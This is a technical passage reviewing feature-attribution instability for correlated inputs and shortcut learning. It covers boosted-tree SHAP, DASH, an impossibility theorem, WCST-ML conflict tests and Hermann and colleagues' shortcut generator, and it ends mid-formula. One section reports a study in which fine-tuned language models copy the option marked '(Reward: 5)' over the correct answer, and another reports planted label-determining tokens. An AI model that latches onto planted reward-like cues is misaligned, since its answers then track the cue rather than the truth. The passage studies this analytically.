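Suppose columns A and B are near-copies. At the first split, they would reduce the error by almost the same amount, so small chance differences in the sample determine which one the tree uses. If it uses A, the next tree has to fit the error that remains after the split on A. According to Caraker and colleagues, the pattern in that remaining error slightly favours A, so later trees choose A more often. Over hundreds of trees, these small advantages add up until the model relies mostly on A and SHAP gives A most of the credit. With another random seed, the same thing could happen to B, with hardly any effect on the predictions.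 Caraker and colleagues call this first-mover bias.

They illustrate it with a simplified version of boosting in which each step fits a straight line to one column. Both columns have variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the outcome is A plus noise. After one step on A, the residual *r* is (1 − *η*)A plus noise. The gain from using a column next is its squared covariance with the residual, so the two gains have the ratio

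$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,A)^2}{\mathrm{Cov}(r,B)^2}=\frac{(1-\eta)^2}{\rho^2(1-\eta)^2}=\frac{1}{\rho^2},$$

which is about 1.23 at ρ = 0.9. However, the ratio was already 1/ρ² before the first step, because A is the only real cause of the outcome here. Choosing A first gave it no additional advantage.

The testbed's outcome depends equally on every copy, and in that case the simplified model gives the opposite result. If the outcome is (A + B)/2 plus noise, then after one step on A the covariances are

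$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,A)=\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r,B)=\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}(1-\eta\rho).$$

The second is larger, so the next step uses B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line boosting alternates between the copies like this. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to splits at thresholds, trees several levels deep, and the common practice of training each tree on only a random subset of the columns. This is plausible, but they did not test these causes separately.

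The direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied the number of trees at ρ = 0.9 and tracked how much of a group's total importance belonged to its top column. An equal split would give that column 20%. In a single boosted model, its share kept growing as the number of trees increased. When the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and the scores were averaged, the share stayed flat.

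### Averaging over independent models

If a model relies more on one copy than another by chance, averaging the scores of many independently trained models should even out the differences. The simplest way is to train 30 models with the same settings and different random seeds, then average their SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, DASH. It trains 200 models with randomly chosen settings and limits each tree to between 10% and 50% of the columns, which forces the models to use different copies. It then discards models that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that differ most in which columns they use (about 12 in practice), and averages their SHAP values.

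They compared both kinds of averaging with two single models. One was the best of 30 models with different settings, which is how people commonly choose a model. The other had about 15,000 trees, roughly as many as all 200 DASH models combined.

| Stability of the ranking | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large single model | 0.955 | 0.938 | not reported |
| Best of 30 models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 |
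| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

On the simulated data, averaging over seeds was as stable as DASH. Averaging 30 models picked at random from those that predicted well gave a stability of 0.976. The benefit therefore comes from training the models independently, and DASH's method of selecting them adds almost nothing to stability here.

Caraker and colleagues also count the very large model's low stability as strong evidence that sequential training is a main cause of the instability, but this model was the least stable even at ρ = 0, where there are no copies to choose between. Its stability was 0.018 below DASH's at ρ = 0 and 0.039 below at ρ = 0.9, so nearly half of the gap was present without any correlation. It also predicted worse than the others, with a typical error of 0.73 at ρ = 0.9 compared with 0.61 for the best of 30, which suggests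 that it had fitted noise.

Another experiment crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds at ρ = 0.9 to measure how much of the variation in importance scores came from each. For the best single model, 41% came from the model seed and 38% from the data. For DASH, 16% came from the seed and 74% from the data. Averaging removes most of the arbitrariness of training but leaves the uncertainty from a limited sample.

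The breast cancer dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, including the radius, perimeter and area of the same nuclei. Twenty-one pairs of columns have a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value. All 50 runs used the same rows, so only the training varied, but the best single model still had a stability of only 0.376. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 gave a stability of 0.339. Caraker and colleagues explain that many settings predict about equally well on these data, so the best one differs from run to run. The instability therefore comes from selecting a model as well as from the order of splits within one.

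DASH did better than seed averaging on these data, but its extra steps do not always help. On an 81-column dataset of superconducting materials, DASH scored 0.964, while averaging the models with the best predictions scored 0.976.

### Whether an equal split is correct

Caraker and colleagues also report accuracy, which is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the equal split. At ρ = 0.9, accuracy was 0.988 for DASH and 0.978 for the best single model. They warn against reading this as independent evidence for DASH, because DASH is designed to produce an equal split. If a model ignores column B, a copy of column A, a method that correctly credits only A would get a lower accuracy.

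The equal split is a good standard for describing the data, since the columns in a group have identical coefficients, but any particular model can use those columns unequally. DASH comes closer to describing retraining, because it measures how much credit a column gets on average over many training runs. However, those runs deliberately restrict the columns, so they may use the copies more evenly than an analyst's normal runs. Seed averaging, by contrast, keeps the analyst's own settings.

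This difference matters when the copies are not equally important. In another simulation, the outcome was twice column A plus noise, and B was correlated with A but had no effect. At ρ = 0.9, the best single model gave B 6.8% of the total credit, seed averaging gave it 7.4% and DASH gave it 8.9%. DASH's figure rose to 17.3% at ρ = 0.95. All of that credit is wrong as a description of what causes the outcome. But marginal SHAP gives credit only to columns that a model uses, so the models must have used B to some extent. DASH's restriction on columns makes this more likely.

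### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, no ranking can describe every model correctly and also stay the same across seeds. They define three properties of a ranking. It is faithful to a model if it puts column A above column B whenever A has the higher importance score in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it ranks every pair of columns without ties.

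The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two columns A and B in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which A scores higher and another in which B does. A complete ranking must place one column above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking must also place A above B for the model in which B scores higher. But a ranking that is faithful to that model must place B above A, which is a contradiction.

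The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the main question is when the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever the two columns play the same role in the data and the training method treats all columns alike. If a model scores A higher, swapping the two columns throughout gives an equally good model that scores B higher. Under this symmetry, each order occurs in half of the training runs, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. Conditional Shapley values don't help if the columns have equal effects, because the same swapping argument applies.

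High correlation between two columns isn't enough to make their order of importance vary from model to model. In the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order differed in 48% of pairs of models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ more in importance, and their order differed in only 2% of pairs. In a set of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the order never changed.

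Training must also involve some randomness. XGBoost can use random samples of rows and columns. With both kinds of sampling switched off, 50 models with different seeds all gave the same ranking, but that ranking can change if the data change. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the breast cancer rows, 45 of the 435 pairs of columns were unstable. On a fixed set of rows, random sampling within XGBoost had made 67 pairs unstable.

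Their remedy is to give up completeness and report a tie between interchangeable columns. Averaging gives exact ties only if each column in a group is the favourite equally often, which rarely happens by chance in a small ensemble, so an analyst needs a statistical test to decide when a difference is too small to count. Their suggested test is to train at least five models and declare a tie if the average difference between two columns is less than 1.96 standard errors.

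Averaging can also take many models to settle the order of two features with similar attributions. For worst perimeter and worst area, the order reversed 45% of the time between averages of ten models and 30% between averages of 25. The rate fell to zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so there was only one such average. By the paper's formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

### How uneven and how common

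*The Attribution Impossibility* also gives a formula for the size of the imbalance. Suppose A and B have correlation ρ and A is the column that the first tree splits on. Once A is known, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of B's variance is new, the same factor that reduced conditional importance in the linear case. From this, Caraker and colleagues argue that out of *T* splits, A should receive *T*/(2 − ρ²) and B should receive (1 − ρ²)*T*/(2 − ρ²). If a column's importance is proportional to its number of splits, then

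$$\frac{\text{importance of A}}{\text{importance of B}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At ρ = 0.9, the ratio of splits on A to splits on B is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so 84% of the splits use A and 16% use B. The ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

A computer proof checker has verified the derivation, but the split counts and the proportionality are axioms, so the proof does not show that real boosted trees obey them. The measured imbalance is much smaller than the formula predicts. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep, 1.9 for six levels and 2.5 for ten. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and for single-split trees they replace it with 1/(1 − 0.6ρ²), which gives 1.9 at ρ = 0.9, close to the measured 2.0. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on any of this, because its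 proof needs only a change of order, however small the difference in scores.

To estimate how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of columns with an absolute correlation above 0.5, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The proportion was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 columns and 93% for the rest.

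Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as an underestimate, because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. They give the probability of detecting one as 60% in one passage and 32% in another. But the survey can also overcount, because a pair whose less common order has a true frequency of 5% has about a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold in 20 models. A wide table can contain hundreds of correlated pairs, so these false positives probably contribute to the high rate among datasets with many columns. The criterion also counts reversals between two columns that hardly affect the predictions. The survey shows that some reordering is normal in benchmark tables, but not how often it would change a conclusion that matters to someone.

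Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five forms of income, such as salary and bonus, whose correlation was 0.7, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Salary and bonus changed places most often. For these applicants, a statement that their income was too low would be more reliable than one that singled out their bonus.

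### Giving copies little or no credit

Averaging over models divides the credit among copies. An analyst who wants a short list of columns without duplicates may prefer a score that gives a column credit only for what the others lack. *MCIR* defines such a score using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each column *i*, the method selects a few strongly related columns as its neighbours. Let *H*ᵢ be the information that the neighbours alone provide about the model's output, and let *U*ᵢ be the extra information that column *i* adds once the neighbours are known. The score is

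$$C_i=\frac{2U_i}{2U_i+H_i}.$$

It ranges from 0, when the column adds nothing to its neighbours, to 1, when the neighbours provide no information on their own.

The test case has an original column *x*₁ and a noisy copy, *x*₂ = α*x*₁ + √(1 − α²)*e*, where *e* is independent noise. Both have variance 1, so α is their correlation. The output is *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₃ plus noise with variance 0.25, and the copy has no effect of its own. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each other's only neighbour. The exact scores then follow from the formulas for normal variables:

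| Correlation α | Score of the original | Score of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copy scores 0 throughout because it adds nothing once the original is known. At α = 0.9, a measure that ignored the neighbours would assign the copy 71% as much information as the original. However, the original's score also falls as the copy improves, even though the original's effect on the output never changes. An analyst who discarded every column with a score near 0 could lose both, including the strongest influence on the output.

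These values are exact for a known distribution, but the method has to estimate them from real data. In *MCIR*, the score had its clearest advantage over SHAP and other methods in experiments with injected near-duplicate columns. The results on real data were mixed.

The score also measures how distinctive a column is, not how much it affects the output. A column with a tiny effect scores 1 if its neighbours carry no information about the output, and one with a large effect scores close to 0 if it has a good copy. The ranking is therefore more useful for removing duplicates than for finding the main influences on a prediction.

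When the copies are identical, both score 0, just as both had a leave-one-out effect of 0 under the OR rule. The method then needs an outside tie-breaker, which could be to compare the second column with the first but not the first with the second. Alternatively, the pair can be scored as a group. DASH can't identify an original either, but it gives identical copies roughly equal positive scores, which shows that the information they share matters to the models.

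## Images and prompts in which several cues predict the label equally well

The five columns in each of Caraker and colleagues' groups were interchangeable, so chance largely decided which one a model relied on. An object's colour and shape can also be equally good cues (properties of the input that predict the label), but they are not interchangeable, because a network has to do different work to extract each. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons, which were smaller, in the other two corners, so the network could have used shape, size or position. It classified new images of the same kind correctly, which any of the three cues would have allowed. Its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched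 the label, so it had been using position.

This is the idea behind a conflict test, a test set in which cues that agreed in training point to different labels.

### The WCST-ML design

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general procedure. They named it WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people change the rule they use to sort cards.

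Suppose every image has one of *L* colours and one of *L* shapes. The combinations form a grid, and the training set contains only its diagonal, where the colour number and shape number match. With three of each, the training images might be red squares labelled 1, green ellipses labelled 2 and blue triangles labelled 3. A network can get every label right from colour alone or from shape alone.

The test set covers the whole grid, including red triangles and blue squares. Scimeca and colleagues score the same predictions once against the colour labels and once against the shape labels. For *K* cues, the score for cue *k* is

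$$A_k=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{c}P\big(\hat y(c)=c_k\big),$$

where *c* runs over the cells of the grid, *c*ₖ is the value of cue *k* in that cell, and *ŷ*(*c*) is the network's answer for a random image from it. A network that always goes by colour scores 1 for colour and 1/*L* for every other cue, because the colour label agrees with each of the others on 1/*L* of the grid.

A high score for one cue limits the scores for the others. With two cues, a prediction can match both only on the diagonal, where the cues indicate the same label, so the two scores can't add up to more than 1 + 1/*L*. A network with three classes that followed colour on half of the conflicting images and shape on the other half would score 67% for each. A low score for shape may therefore mean only that the network usually followed colour when the two cues conflicted.

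Scimeca and colleagues applied the design to two datasets. DSprites consists of simple shapes on a black background in every combination of shape, scale, orientation and position. They added four colours, which increased the dataset to about 2.9 million images. The competing cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation, with three classes each, and position varied at random. UTKFace contains 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, which served as three cues with two classes each.

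They trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet20, and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

### Which cues won

On DSprites, colour scored close to 100% with all three kinds of network. For the fully connected network and the transformer, the other cues scored about 33%, as they must when a network uses colour alone. ResNet20 relied on colour slightly less and also responded to scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

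The result for faces was less lopsided. Ethnicity scored highest, followed by gender and then age, in all three kinds of network, but none of these cues was enough to explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. This makes the photographs a weaker test than the drawings, because the experimenter doesn't know every cue that predicts the label.

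The networks could also use the cues they had not favoured. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the set of predictive cues, networks trained on DSprites relied most on scale. When they removed ethnicity, networks trained on UTKFace relied most on gender. The order of the remaining cues did not change.

The scores also varied little across the ten starting points, unlike the rankings of interchangeable columns in boosted trees. Two columns can be expected to each come first half the time only if they play the same role in the data and in training. Colour and shape don't, so the same one can come first every time.

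### Flat minima and the abundance of solutions

Ordinary training on the diagonal images almost never produces a network that classifies by orientation. Scimeca and colleagues obtained one by training on the whole grid with orientation as the label, and did the same for each of the other cues. All of these networks also classify the diagonal images correctly, so each is a solution to the original task, which raises the question of why ordinary training produces one of them and not the others.

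They first looked at how quickly the loss on the diagonal images rises as the parameters move away from each solution. The loss stayed low over a wide region around the colour solution (a flat minimum) but rose steeply around the orientation solution. For faces, the differences were smaller and did not follow the order of preference. The loss surface was steeper around the gender solution than around the age solution, although the networks favoured gender over age.

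Next they estimated how much of the parameter space leads to each solution. They took a ResNet20 that used a known cue, shifted its parameters by a random amount and trained it again for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Networks that had used colour returned to it even after a large shift. Those that had used shape, scale or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the shift grew, with orientation networks switching at the smallest shifts. They also joined pairs of solutions by a curve along which the loss on the diagonal images stays close to zero. On the curve from colour to orientation, the networks used colour until near the orientation end.

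These results suggest that colour solutions are far more common than the others. But they are based on distances along a few directions, which only roughly indicate volume in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

### Descriptional complexity

Scimeca and colleagues explain the abundance of colour solutions by their simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Earlier theoretical work had argued that if one picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a function *f* obeys roughly

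$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where *K*(*f*) is the complexity of the function and *a* > 0 and *b* are constants. Complex functions should then be exponentially rare. If training tends to find whatever is common, it should favour the cue that takes the simplest function to extract.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used a substitute. They trained ResNet20s of different widths on each cue and recorded the number of parameters in the smallest one that got more than 99% of the training labels right. No network they tried was large enough to do this for orientation.

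| Cue | Parameters needed | Order of preference in ResNet20 | Order by size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The order of preference runs exactly from the simplest cue to the most complex, as the explanation predicts. The last column fits less well. According to the explanation, simple cues win because their solutions are common, yet shape solutions seemed to occupy a larger region than scale solutions, even though scale is simpler and scored higher. Four cues from one dataset are also not much evidence, and Scimeca and colleagues did not estimate complexity for the face cues. Their substitute is the size of the smallest ResNet that can learn the cue, which is closer to how hard the cue is for a ResNet than to the length of a program.

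An earlier experiment supports a related explanation. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained convolutional networks on images in which two cues agreed perfectly, then trained a linear classifier to read each cue from the network's internal activations. Colour was easier to read than shape when those two agreed, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. This suggests that a trained network favours a cue because the cue was already easy to extract before training. Both explanations predict that networks favour colour over shape, so neither experiment distinguishes between them.

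### Symbols and patterns

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, had already found a strong preference of this kind in much simpler images. Each image was a 30 × 30 grid of black and white pixels and belonged to one of three classes. One cue was 27 scattered pixels, spread evenly or gathered in the centre or in a corner, depending on the class. The other was three small symbols, also 27 pixels in total, placed at random. Two crosses (×) and one plus sign meant class 1, one cross and two plus signs meant class 2, and three plus signs meant class 3.

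They made four datasets of 30,000 images each. One had both cues, one had only the symbols and one had only the pattern. The last had both cues, but in 23% of its images the pattern belonged to the wrong class. They trained fully connected networks on each dataset and tested them on all four. These are the average accuracies over five runs for networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons:

| Trained on | Both cues | Symbols only | Pattern only | 23% wrong patterns |
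|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 33.3% | 96.2% | 75.6% |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 100% | 38.7% | 68.0% |
| Pattern only | 79.2% | 33.5% | 99.3% | 64.3% |
| 23% wrong patterns | 96.3% | 85.0% | 77.4% | 87.1% |

After training on both cues, the networks were almost perfect on patterns and at chance on symbols. However, an image with only symbols has half the usual number of black pixels, so it is unlike any of their training images, and that alone can lower accuracy. Networks trained only on symbols classified them perfectly, but their accuracy fell to 67.9% when a pattern was also present.

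The dataset with wrong patterns avoids this problem because its images contain the usual pixels. A network that used only the pattern would classify at most about 77% of them correctly, and the networks trained on both cues classified 75.6% correctly. Together, the two tests are good evidence that these networks ignored the symbols. When trained on the dataset with wrong patterns, where the symbols predicted the label better, the networks used both cues.

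Wolnitza and Dellen explain the networks' preference for the pattern by how much faster they learn it. Networks needed an average of 849 epochs to learn the symbols alone and 95 to learn the pattern alone. With both cues available, they finished training in 46 epochs, so training stopped long before they would have learned the symbols.

### A reliable annotation in fine-tuning data

How easy a cue is also depends on what a model has already learned. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on prompts whose worked examples contained two features that predicted the label equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. A small program can detect punctuation far more easily than sentiment, but a model trained on large amounts of text already represents sentiment well.

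*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, November 2026) fine-tuned three open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions with a planted cue. The 8,000 questions came from CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday knowledge. The text "(Reward: 5)" always followed the correct option, and "(Reward: 0)" followed each of the others. Every training answer was correct, so a model could learn to answer the question, to copy the letter of the option marked "(Reward: 5)", or to do either one depending on the input.

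In the conflict test, Jia and Wu moved the high value to a randomly chosen wrong option. Models fine-tuned with annotations picked that option on 97% to 100% of 300 questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models fine-tuned on the same task without them. Separate models trained with annotations worded as "Score", "Temperature" or the nonsense word "Florp" behaved in much the same way.

The models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly without any annotation, not much worse than models that had never seen an annotation. An evaluation on ordinary questions would therefore miss the dependence on annotations.

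Jia and Wu also measured the scores that the models gave to the option letters as the next word. Their capture rate is the share of questions on which the marked wrong option scores highest. On 294 questions, the capture rate was 100% for both Qwen3 and Gemma with the misleading cue. Without a cue, the same wrong options scored highest on 8% of the questions for Qwen3 and 5% for Gemma. On about 80% of the questions, the model ranked the correct option first without the cue and the marked wrong option first with it.

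They used the same measure to compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the correct letter, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the correct letter over a wrong one. In DPO, a setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. All the models compared were versions of Qwen3.

| Training method | Capture with cue on a wrong option | Capture without a cue |
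|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.0% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The first column of rates averages three training runs, and the second comes from one. The bottom row is not evidence about the cue, because that model gave option A the highest score on every question, and A was the marked wrong option in 17.3% of them. The model with β = 0.1 also favoured A, but when Jia and Wu left out the questions whose marked option was A, capture was still 52% to 58%.

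Preference tuning can thus produce the same dependence, but the table doesn't show that it produces less than supervised training does, because the supervised model's learning rate was ten times as high. Jia and Wu also couldn't compare finished answers, because the DPO models started writing out their reasoning and reached the test's eight-token limit before answering.

It is also unclear how much of the dependence on the cue came from fine-tuning. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned only on general instructions, with no annotated questions, followed the misleading cue in 59.7% of its answers. Training on plain CommonsenseQA questions may suppress an existing tendency to follow the cue, while training with a reliable annotation may preserve and strengthen it.

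### What a conflict test leaves open

In the OR example at the start, each copy was either present or absent. A program that read both copies gave the same outputs as one that read the second only when the first was missing. Cues with several possible values can also disagree, and the answer then shows which cue takes precedence. Testing with conflicting cues can therefore distinguish some programs that give the same outputs when cues are removed.

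It doesn't show how the model behaves when the winning cue is absent. An idealised version of Jia and Wu's models picks the marked option if there is one and otherwise answers the question correctly. Its output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we test it by removing information, either the annotation or the question is enough for a correct answer, and having neither gives 0 if we ignore lucky guesses. This is the OR rule, so the annotation and the question each get a Shapley value of ½.

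Now suppose that, instead of removing an item, one replaces it with a version that points to a different answer. With the question intact and the annotation moved, the output is 0. With the annotation intact and the question replaced, it is 1. The Shapley values become

$$\phi_{\text{annotation}}=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_{\text{question}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

Both results correctly describe the same model. The annotation determines its answer when present, but the model can answer from the question alone if the annotation is missing.

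Tests with a single cue are needed to show whether such a backup exists. Jia and Wu also trained models on school mathematics problems with a perfectly reliable marker. In the conflict test, cue-following was again close to 100%, but accuracy without the marker was only 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with a marker that was right half the time. Results also depend on how the cue is removed. When every option carried the high value, so that the annotation no longer singled one out, Qwen3 and Llama still answered 80% and 74% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, but Gemma answered only 37% correctly.

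The cue a network follows when two cues conflict may not be the one it relies on most, and this difference has caused a long dispute about how networks classify photographs. In a well-known 2019 experiment, Geirhos and others made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and convolutional networks mostly classified them by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time instead. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroys local shape. They concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape.

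The two manipulations may not degrade the images equally, however. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared blurred and distorted images in which the categories remained about equally easy to separate. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which again suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

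Conflict images can also be poor tests if one cue is hard to see. The usual score for the 2019 images is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they tested convolutional networks with all possible labels allowed, the answers matched the shape on only 4% of these images and the texture on 21%, so most matched neither. DSprites largely avoids this problem because a red triangle is drawn as clearly as a red square.

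### Conflict tests as answer keys

A nearly perfect score in WCST-ML is strong evidence of which cue an attribution method should credit. If a network names the colour everywhere on the grid, changing the shape never changes its answer, even on the diagonal images, where the cues agree. A method that explains the chosen label by the effect of changing each cue should therefore credit colour alone. The correct attribution is less certain for a method that explains the network's numerical scores, since shape could still affect the scores without changing the label. In Jia and Wu's test of Qwen3, the correct option led the designated wrong one by 13.4 points on average without an annotation and by 23.7 with the annotation on the correct option. Both the question and the annotation therefore contributed to the score, although the model followed the annotation almost every time the two conflicted.

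Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted special tokens that determined the label into some of the texts in three datasets. They first checked that models trained on these data had learned to use the tokens. These models labelled new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data were at chance. The researchers then counted how often each attribution method ranked the planted token first. For BERT, a transformer, ranking tokens by the size of their gradient put the planted token first in 99% of short film reviews, but multiplying the gradient by the input did so in only 29%. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, the figures were 95% and 100%. Results were very similar in a conflict version, where the token always contradicted the original label.

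When a cue determines the prediction for only some of the inputs where cues conflict, the tester can check each input separately. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images of digits with accompanying text. A small marker in the corner of some images indicated the digit 0. On other digits, the marker led the classifier to answer 0 in 83% of cases, and they scored attribution methods only on those cases. Their own method, which edits the input until the prediction changes, found the marker with an overlap of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The best of the other methods reached 0.56, and multiplying the gradient by the input scored 0. The selection probably helped their method, since it kept only images in which the marker had led the classifier to answer 0 despite the digit. It also means the scores don't apply to images where the marker and the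 digit agree.

Another approach is to compare many models that depend on a cue to different degrees. *Hide and Seek* (2026) strengthens a planted shortcut step by step in two image datasets and uses a gap in accuracy to measure the classifier's growing reliance on it. The scores of the paper's own attribution method correlated with this gap at 0.85 and 0.82 in the two datasets. For one version of a competing method, the correlation was 0.71 in one dataset and −0.62 in the other, so testing only on the first dataset would have been misleading.

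Repeated training runs show whether an answer key for one model also holds for the next. The preference for colour was stable enough across runs that its answer key probably does. Jia and Wu found less stability when they trained models on "Reward" and tested them on "Cost". Llama followed the misleading cue on 67.9% of the questions on average, but the standard deviation across training runs was 19 percentage points. An answer key from one of those runs could be wrong for another, even with the same data and architecture.

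## Varying how predictive and how easy to learn a duplicate cue is

In Scimeca and colleagues' training images, every cue predicted the label perfectly, so a network could rely on one cue over another only because it was easier to extract. Real cues usually differ in reliability too. Hermann and Lampinen tested how networks trade reliability against ease of extraction, using inputs of 32 binary digits. The first half carried an easy feature that a linear layer can extract, and the second half carried a hard one that requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched in only 80%.

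That experiment had only two levels of difficulty. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built a generator that lets an experimenter adjust a cue's predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that the cue alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. They call the more available cue the shortcut and the more predictive one the core feature.

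### The generator

Each example has a class *y*, either −1 or +1, and two latent features that the network never receives directly: *z*ₛ, the shortcut, and *z*_c, the core feature. Given the class, they follow the distribution

$$\begin{pmatrix}z_s\\ z_c\end{pmatrix}\Big|\;y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\left(\begin{pmatrix}y\mu_s\\ y\mu_c\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\sigma\\ \sigma&1\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

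The best guess of the class from one feature is its sign. If *y* is +1, the feature equals μ plus standard normal noise, so its sign is right whenever the noise is above −μ. The other class is the mirror image. Predictivity is therefore the normal distribution function of the mean:

$$p_i=\Pr\big(y=\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)=\Phi(\mu_i).$$

A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04. At a mean of 0 the feature is useless for prediction, and no finite mean makes it perfectly predictive.

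The two features are correlated partly because both depend on the class. The covariance σ is the correlation that remains within a class, and in most of the experiments it was 0.6. It strongly affects how much a good classifier should use the weaker feature. The optimal classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum, with weights proportional to

$$\mu_s-\sigma\mu_c\quad\text{and}\quad \mu_c-\sigma\mu_s.$$

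With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the weights are 1.04 and 1.28 if σ is 0, but 0.27 and 0.66 if σ is 0.6. The shortcut's weight falls to zero at a shortcut predictivity of about 0.78 and is negative below that, because a high shortcut value then mainly indicates noise that has also raised the core feature. An equal split of the credit would be the wrong standard for most of these datasets, even as a description of them.

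### Amplification and nesting

The network's input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where *w*ₛ and *w*_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α, called amplification, makes a feature larger in the input without changing its predictivity. Only the ratio αₛ/α_c matters, and Hermann and colleagues raised it as high as 64.

A linear model shows why amplification should make a feature easier to learn. If the model's input weights are *v*, the shortcut's coefficient is βₛ = αₛ(*w*ₛ·*v*). A gradient step changes *v* in proportion to αₛ, and the formula for βₛ multiplies that change by αₛ again, so βₛ moves in proportion to αₛ². At a ratio of 64, the shortcut's coefficient initially moves 4,096 times as fast as the core feature's if both would reduce the error equally. Amplification therefore changes which feature the model learns first, but a fully trained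 linear model makes the same predictions at any ratio because it can offset a larger feature with a smaller weight.

Availability can also depend on nesting, in which the generator passes a feature through a random network of several layers before adding it to the input. A model must undo those layers to recover the feature. The difference between colour and shape is more like a difference in nesting than one in amplification.

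### Measuring reliance

After training, Hermann and colleagues test the model on 900 probes, which form a 30 × 30 grid over the two latent features. In half of the probes the features have opposite signs, so the grid contains a conflict test. They then compare the model's answers with the sign of each feature:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

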